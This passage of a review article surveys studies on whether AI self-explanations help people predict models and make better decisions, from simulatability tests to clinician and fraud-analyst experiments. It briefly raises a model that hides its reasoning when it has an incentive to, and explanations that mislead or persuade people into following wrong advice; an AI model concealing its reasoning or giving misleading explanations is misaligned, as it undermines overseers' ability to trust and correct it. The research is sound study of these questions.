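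- Simulation generality is the diversity of the questions for which the explanation implies an answer, calculated as one minus their average similarity to each other.

An explanation can be general and imprecise. The one about birds is both if the model knows that penguins can't fly. In a real example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there.

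On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between how precise an explanation was and how plausible people found it. Training a model to give explanations that people like might therefore not make it more predictable. But their method had no baseline round, so it can't show how much of the 81–84% was due to the explanations.

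In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The volunteers were all students, and most used language models frequently. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four made a specific change, such as adding background facts or turning "all birds" into "some birds".

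The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy, six points, came on follow-ups with added background facts. On the three sets that language models had written freely, accuracy changed by −2, 1 and 0 points. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a change this small could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because accuracy hardly improved.

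The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped so little. People did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but got stuck when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took the comparison as a sign of how the model would judge police work.

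### Models as stand-ins for human predictors

Most recent studies have replaced the human predictors with language models, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply. Researchers usually give a model the same material a person would see and ask it for a prediction. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, instead trained new models to imitate the original one. Some of the new models received explanations along with the inputs, and others received only the inputs. The explanation's score was the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Sun and colleagues treat this score as an approximation of how useful an explanation is to people, because earlier work found that the two were correlated.

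Both methods depend on the assumption that what helps a model predict will also help a person. Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to people and to two language models. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and about 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two points for people.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. The table shows GPT-3.5's results in one typical condition.

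| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The overall gain is 33 points, but the guesses became only four points more accurate. The explanation mostly made the model guess more often.

The evidence on whether models predict as people do is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human predictors about as well as those people agreed with one another. The people had passed a qualifying test and followed detailed rules about what an explanation implies, which probably made them easier to imitate. In Hong and Roth's study, where people could reason as they liked, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. To replace people in these studies,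 a model would have to benefit from the same explanations about as much as people do, which agreement doesn't directly measure.

The most positive results on self-explanations all depend on language models standing in for people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a profile that differed in one or two details.

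Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the loan example, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, so the normalised gain is 10/30, or a third. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

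Mayne and colleagues then swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer, and these worked nearly as well. For example, the normalised gain among the GPT-5 models was 36% with a model's own explanations and 32% with another model's. The paper emphasises the remaining advantage, which appeared in all five model families, as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but most of the benefit came from information that an outside model could also supply.

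Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several explanation formats for three small models that answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini tried to predict each model's exact answer to a second question about the same passage. The model's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, and a justification written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. Naming the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word added almost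 nothing. A more fluently written version of the attribution evidence added only about two points.

Again, much of the benefit was not specific to the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also depend on the task, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's earlier study found such an advantage. Explanations may help less outside structured questions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models' explanations of their behaviour on open-ended prompts gave five model predictors no advantage.

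### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

A prediction test can show that people failed to learn from an explanation, but not what they wrongly concluded from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves that showed how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied. The interviewer asked four questions for each explanation, and no single explanation could answer all four.

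People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and worked one out from their own assumptions. The counterfactual explanation showed only the smallest change that would produce a different score, but seven of the nine participants thought the features in it were the most important ones for the original decision. Four assumed they could tell which way to change a feature from the fact that it had lowered the score. All nine used the curves to rank features by importance, which the curves can't support.

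All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants. This matters for forward simulation, in which people use explained cases to predict new ones. If the explanations describe single cases, a person may understand them perfectly and still have no sound basis for predicting new ones.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations together, some used one to confirm their misreading of another. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations often did not correct the original mistake. Xuan and colleagues then built a version that first tells the user why the current explanation can't answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, this version made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

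### From predictions to decisions

Researchers usually care about prediction tests because they hope people who can predict a model will use it better. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption in 2020 and found that results on proxy tasks, such as predicting an AI system's output, did not carry over to actual decisions. The language-model studies have mostly left the question open. Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether more predictable models are easier to debug or learn from.

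Learning to predict a model might not help people make better decisions with it, because someone could predict every output without knowing which ones are mistakes. A doctor with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen doesn't need to predict it, but does need to know whether it is right. Being able to predict the model would help only if the doctor also knew enough medicine to see where its rule fails.

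The hotel-review experiments suggest that an explanation can help people make a decision without much helping them predict the model. In the experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, highlighted words helped people judge for themselves whether reviews were genuine. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, highlighting barely improved people's predictions of a model's verdicts on the same kind of review. The comparison is rough, partly because Arora and colleagues removed the highlighting before the test. Still, a researcher who ran only the prediction test might have discarded an explanation that helped with the decision.

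The main reply is that some decisions depend on predicting the model. An auditor, or a company considering a release, has to judge how a model will behave on untested inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose accurate explanation is that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but the explanation is very useful because an auditor can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept. Someone deciding which tasks to give a model is in a similar position, since they must choose before they see its answers.

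I find this reply convincing for decisions about a whole model, though current tests only partly support it. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations would stay informative if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

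## Controlled experiments on AI-assisted decisions

Researchers can measure how explanations affect decisions by giving people cases with known answers, varying what an AI system shows them, and counting how many cases they get right. Most of these experiments use lay people, often crowd workers. The AI's advice usually makes their decisions more accurate. On average, adding an explanation improves accuracy little beyond the advice alone, and in some experiments it makes people more likely to follow wrong advice.

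### One experiment from start to finish

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a weakness in earlier experiments that had found benefits from explanations. In nearly all of them, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI system that explained its verdicts, but the system alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have raised their scores.

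Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. In pilot studies, people working without the AI scored 85–87% on the reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

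Someone who joined the beer experiment first had to classify four of six sample reviews correctly. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of these conditions:

- no AI help
- the AI's verdict and its confidence, as a percentage
- the verdict and confidence, with highlighting on the words that most supported the verdict
- an "adaptive" version, which also highlighted words for the opposite verdict, but only when the AI's confidence was low

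LIME selected the highlighted words. In another condition, one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand, to test whether better explanations would help more. Another version, used on all three tasks, always gave reasons for the second most likely answer as well.

Each participant judged 50 reviews and found out after each one whether they had been right. They earned five cents for every correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Always copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, would not earn a bonus. The session took 13 minutes on average and paid $3.35. About 100 people completed each condition.

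People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw the highlighting got 88%. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding an explanation never significantly improved their accuracy. The beer experiment was precise enough to make a benefit of much more than one percentage point unlikely. It was also a demanding test of explanations, because the confidence score already gave people without them some idea of when to doubt the AI.

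The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right and eight wrong, so a one-point gain in accuracy on the 42 would offset a loss of about five points on the eight. An explanation could therefore make people much worse at catching the AI's errors without changing their overall score much.

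The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, explanations raised accuracy by about five points. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to discount its advice. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

As intended, the adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but accuracy didn't rise. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the person can then work out the right one, and the adaptive explanations gave no warning when the AI was confident but wrong. The hand-picked phrases didn't improve accuracy either, although 53% of participants on the beer task called them useful, compared with 38% for LIME's.

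Participants also described how they had used the AI. Only 5% of those whose answers the researchers analysed said they had used the explanations to check its reasoning. Another 9% said they had used the highlighting to read faster. That might be a benefit, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked 300 people to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone in census records had a high income. One group had no help, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a simple rule explaining it. On the income task, the prediction improved accuracy and the explanation made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, neither significantly improved accuracy. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that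 without the group that saw only the prediction, they could have wrongly credited the explanation with the improvement on the income task.

Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they found no sign that explanations made people follow the AI more often, so the persuasive effect isn't universal. It may depend on the kind of explanation, since a rule about a defendant's age and prior offences is perhaps less convincing than highlighted words in a review.

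### The average across experiments

Small experiments can easily miss small effects. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 people in each group and designed their experiment to detect a medium-sized effect. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it combines many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 reports.

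Haag put results from different tasks on one scale by using the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, about two thirds of people score within 12 points of the average, and a standardised difference of 0.09 is about one point of accuracy (0.09 × 12). On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where the standard deviation was only 5 or 6 points, it would be about half a point.

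| Comparison | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) | Points of accuracy, if the standard deviation is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 6.2 |
| AI with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 1.1 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.6 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 3.4 |

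The first row mostly reflects the AI's advice, which the control group didn't have. The second row isolates the effect of the explanations, using data from about 7,700 people. A gain of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more correct decisions in every million, but it may not be real, and it has to be weighed against the time people need to read the explanations.

The last two rows give the main reason for doubt, which is that the estimated benefit rose with the risk of bias and was not statistically significant in the low-risk studies. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist from medical research, which covers problems such as unclear random assignment, participants dropped after the experiment began, and selective reporting. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Haag also counted studies as low-risk when their only fault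 was the lack of a published analysis plan, so even this group may include some results that overstate the benefit.

When Haag left out the four high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero. The benefit of explanations over advice alone is therefore probably very small and could be zero. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.09 reliably, far more than most experiments have had.

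An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) covered fewer studies and had a similar result. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people without AI help, but not better than people with the advice alone.

Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the estimate for feature attributions was significantly above zero, but chance could easily produce differences this large between the three.

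Haag thinks the benefit depends on how well the form of an explanation fits the task, which could explain why some experiments have found large benefits and others harm. However, most of the variation beyond chance came from five unusual results. Without them, the average was still only 0.10, and the remaining results varied little more than chance would produce. The studies don't show a common type of task on which these explanations help a great deal.

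### What the meta-analysis left out

Haag's rules for including studies made the studies easier to compare but narrowed the conclusion. The studies had to measure accuracy on questions with right and wrong answers, which excluded tasks such as estimating a price. They also had to compare separate groups of people, so Haag left out experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations. Haag excluded another eight reports because they didn't give the necessary statistics and their authors didn't reply to emails.

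The rules also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn for the next one. Explanations might be more useful as teaching material than as advice on a current case, but Haag's average can't show whether they are. The average also doesn't measure time saved or whether people's confidence became more accurate. Since it covers attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases, it may not apply to a chatbot's explanations in ordinary prose.

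*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of a kind that Haag excluded. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and another saw how important each feature of the house was to the prediction. A third saw a standard counterfactual, a single set of changes that would have moved the predicted price past a threshold. The last group saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature that would have had this effect, such as any floor area between 110 and 130 square metres.

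Only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations, though the group with standard counterfactuals came close. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues describe the result as clear evidence that intervals are superior. In a later round, participants saw only the details of each house and estimated both its real price and the AI's prediction. No group did better than the others, so people don't seem to have learned much from the explanations that they could use without them.

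In the final round, participants chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. The interval group chose the AI more often, which was usually the better choice because people's own estimates tended to be further off. The advantage disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of the house.

### People and AI against the better of the two

All these comparisons assume that a person makes the final decision. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether the person should be involved at all. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

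The loss came from experiments in which the AI was the better one. There the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
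| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. This fits the results but was not tested directly. If it is right, people will improve on the AI's answers less often as AI systems get better at more tasks.

Neither showing the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, which comes from comparing groups within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that included explanations with others that didn't, and these may have differed in many other ways.

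### Whether feedback would make explanations work

The main reply to these results is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without ever finding out which answers were right. Participants received this outcome feedback during the main task in only 10 of the 74 papers.

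Berger and colleagues again compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse by 0.31 when people had explanations but no feedback, and better by 0.30 when they had both. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They interpret this to mean that an explanation helps once people have learned from experience what it implies about the AI's reliability. For example, someone might notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights a sarcastic phrase.

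This mechanism is plausible, and it is a fair criticism of the experiments. In most workplaces people use the same system for months, so a session of 30 cases in which they aren't told the correct answers may well underestimate what they could achieve. In three experiments with data on each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

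The evidence about explanations is much more limited. Only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations, according to Berger and colleagues' supplement. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so the ones that gave it may have done better for other reasons.

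Two of these four, the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, gave feedback after every decision in every condition. Neither found a significant gain from explanations over advice alone. In the Alufaisan experiment, only 14 of the 200 people with AI help scored higher than the AI on the same cases, and ten of those 14 received no explanation.

These findings don't contradict the re-analysis, because it used a different comparison. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to beat either alone. The combination did beat both, with or without explanations. Their experiment could therefore count as a success for explanations with feedback, even though the explanations added nothing.

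The re-analysis gives good reason to doubt that people and AI together generally do worse than the better of the two alone, but only weak evidence that explanations would help if people had feedback. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. Even if explanations did help people who had feedback, the result would apply only where people can learn the right answer fairly soon. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

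### How closely people read explanations

Explanations may add so little partly because people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 73% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had counted for and against the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

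In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Across all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation 45% of the time.

The 87% probably overstates how inattentive people were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. Participants also took the task seriously, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. They seem to have read selectively, spending about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own choice as on one that didn't. This is a reasonable way to save time, because someone who already agrees with the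 AI benefits from an explanation only if it shows that both are wrong.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well. People with no previous experience of AI did much worse with text explanations. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them almost regardless of whether the advice was good.

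Participants were also far more likely to switch with text or a bar chart than with no explanation. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers added those two formats in a second round, with a different AI model. The whole analysis was also exploratory, since they had designed the study to answer other questions.

People may also be poor judges of whether an explanation has any content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* tested this with chess puzzles. When a participant chose a wrong move during practice, the system recommended the best one. One group got only the recommendation. The second also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

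The group that saw empty explanations and the group that saw useful ones did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the explanations had explained. But the group with useful explanations scored about a quarter higher on the test puzzles, on a measure that combined speed and accuracy. Ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. During practice, the group with empty explanations scored higher than the group without explanations, but its scores fell by about a fifth once the help stopped.

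This small study, with usable test results from 70 people, supports only part of the theory behind it. People were not more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none, as the researchers had predicted they would be. Useful explanations also didn't lead to significantly better test scores than no explanations. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups whose ratings were similar.

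### Making people think first

Designers can try to stop people from accepting AI advice too readily by making them think before they see it. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing. One asked people to make their own decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. According to a summary by Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would therefore probably choose one that led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

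Thinking first could also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. They may have become attached to an answer they had worked for, or had good reasons for it. When the AI was right and participants were wrong, they kept their own answer about half the time, so this design doesn't prevent underreliance.

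Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide before seeing the AI's answer, which may protect them from overreliance. Users of ordinary products that show the AI's answer at once may therefore follow wrong advice more often than participants in these experiments do.

### Explanations written by language models

A chatbot usually gives its answer and explanation together, in fluent prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) first watched people think aloud as they used a language model to answer factual questions. They noticed that supporting details, sources, and inconsistencies within the explanation affected whether people relied on a response. They then measured the effect of each in an experiment with 308 people.

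Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same effect with highlighted words. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

The result for inconsistencies suggests that at least some participants read the explanations carefully, since they could not otherwise have noticed a contradiction. This contrasts with the inattention in Spillner and colleagues' study. People may read a chatbot's prose more closely than a chart of influential facts, or they may find contradictions easier to spot than a hidden instruction.

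The finding about sources is more useful to developers than the one about contradictions, because they can add sources to a product but have little reason to add contradictions. Contradictions will also become a less useful warning if models learn to defend their wrong answers more consistently. The result for sources fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources, which suggests that sources don't just make any answer look more credible.

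Language models can also make recommendations on questions with no definite answer. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked evaluators to screen real entries to a competition for projects that address social problems. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others saw both the recommendation and the model's written reasons.

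Two trade-press articles describe the results. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the model's recommendations alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of four human experts, and adding reasons did not improve them further. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that evaluators followed the recommendations more often when they came with reasons, especially when the recommendation was to reject.

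Accuracy here means agreement with four experts, who might misjudge an unusual project, so it is a weaker measure than accuracy on a logic question. The stronger effect on rejections is a particular concern because organisers rarely find out how a rejected project would have done, whereas someone will probably notice a weak project at a later stage if evaluators pass it.

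## Experiments with professionals and in workplaces

Professionals might use explanations better than the paid online participants in most of the experiments so far. A radiologist can judge whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray looks like a tumour. Professionals also have to answer for their mistakes, which gives them a reason to check the AI's advice. But they often work under time pressure, and an expert who already reads X-rays well may have little to gain from an explanation.

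*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on AI advice for clinicians, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and it can't show whether the differences come from the tasks, the explanations or chance.

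### Clinicians with accurate and biased models

In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's reasoning visible so that clinicians can review it. In an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can catch a model's mistakes this way. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

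Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to read vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous failure of the lungs. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the problem. They worked through two vignettes without AI and six with a model's ratings. Three of the six had ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three had ratings from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a saliency map with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone.

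Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy with AI was as follows:

| | Rating alone | Rating and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The maps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the accurate model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.2-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have done nothing or may have prevented more than half of the loss, but they almost certainly did not prevent all of it.

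The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The maps explaining its predictions highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, which should have made the bias easy to notice. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help when it exposes a glaring fault like this one, but a person still has to recognise the fault and discard the advice. The clinicians may have taken the odd highlighting for a technical flaw in the map. They also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to learn what such a map meant.

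### Explanations for radiologists and other doctors

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a study of 35 neurosurgeons, also found little benefit from saliency maps. The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with the prediction and a map. The maps led some surgeons to change their decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

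Expertise doesn't seem to make explanations more useful. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. If explanations worked mainly by letting people apply their expert knowledge, we would expect experts to benefit most.

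The same paper describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, who compared two types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Some of the 220 doctors saw a box around the area behind the AI's suggestion, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw boxes made the right diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 24% and 26%, a difference that could easily be chance. Boxes also led doctors to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that either type was better than none. Radiologists had prepared the boxes by hand, and an AI system's own highlighting may be less precise.

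Language models can give doctors reasons in prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI help, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different forms:

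- a single diagnosis with little or no justification
- the five most likely diagnoses, with a short reason for each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a single diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for GPT-4's errors, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

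Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Their results support this only when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw a single diagnosis. With the list, they followed GPT-4's wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. A list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility.

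Convincing reasons can also mislead doctors. The AuntMinnie trade-press article *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. When a model gave better reasons, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones. In one case, the model gave a persuasive argument for the wrong type of tumour, and four of five readers accepted it. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, so expertise may protect doctors from bad explanations even if it doesn't help them benefit from good ones.

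Doctors view explanations much more favourably than these results would suggest. In Wagner and Schlippe's *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), 88% of 33 physicians said it was important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw," but many of Jabbour's clinicians followed the model even though they could also see what it was relying on.

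### Fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts led to different conclusions. The analysts review orders for an online retailer, whose system automatically approves orders that a model scores as low-risk and rejects those it scores as high-risk. The analysts decide on the uncertain orders in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave analysts information in stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, according to one of three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter). Half of the orders were fraudulent.

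The analysts judged 62% of orders correctly without the score, 51% with the score alone, and between 57% and 60% with the score and explanations. The explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but the difference between the score alone and the score with explanations was not statistically significant.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% among reviewed orders and let the analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also increased the sample to 500 orders per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and one listing plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in an order's time stamp.

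The most important change was to measure money instead of accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue from perfect ones. They assumed that a customer's future business is worth three times the current order, so a genuine $100 order is worth $400. Declining it by mistake costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these figures:

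Share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

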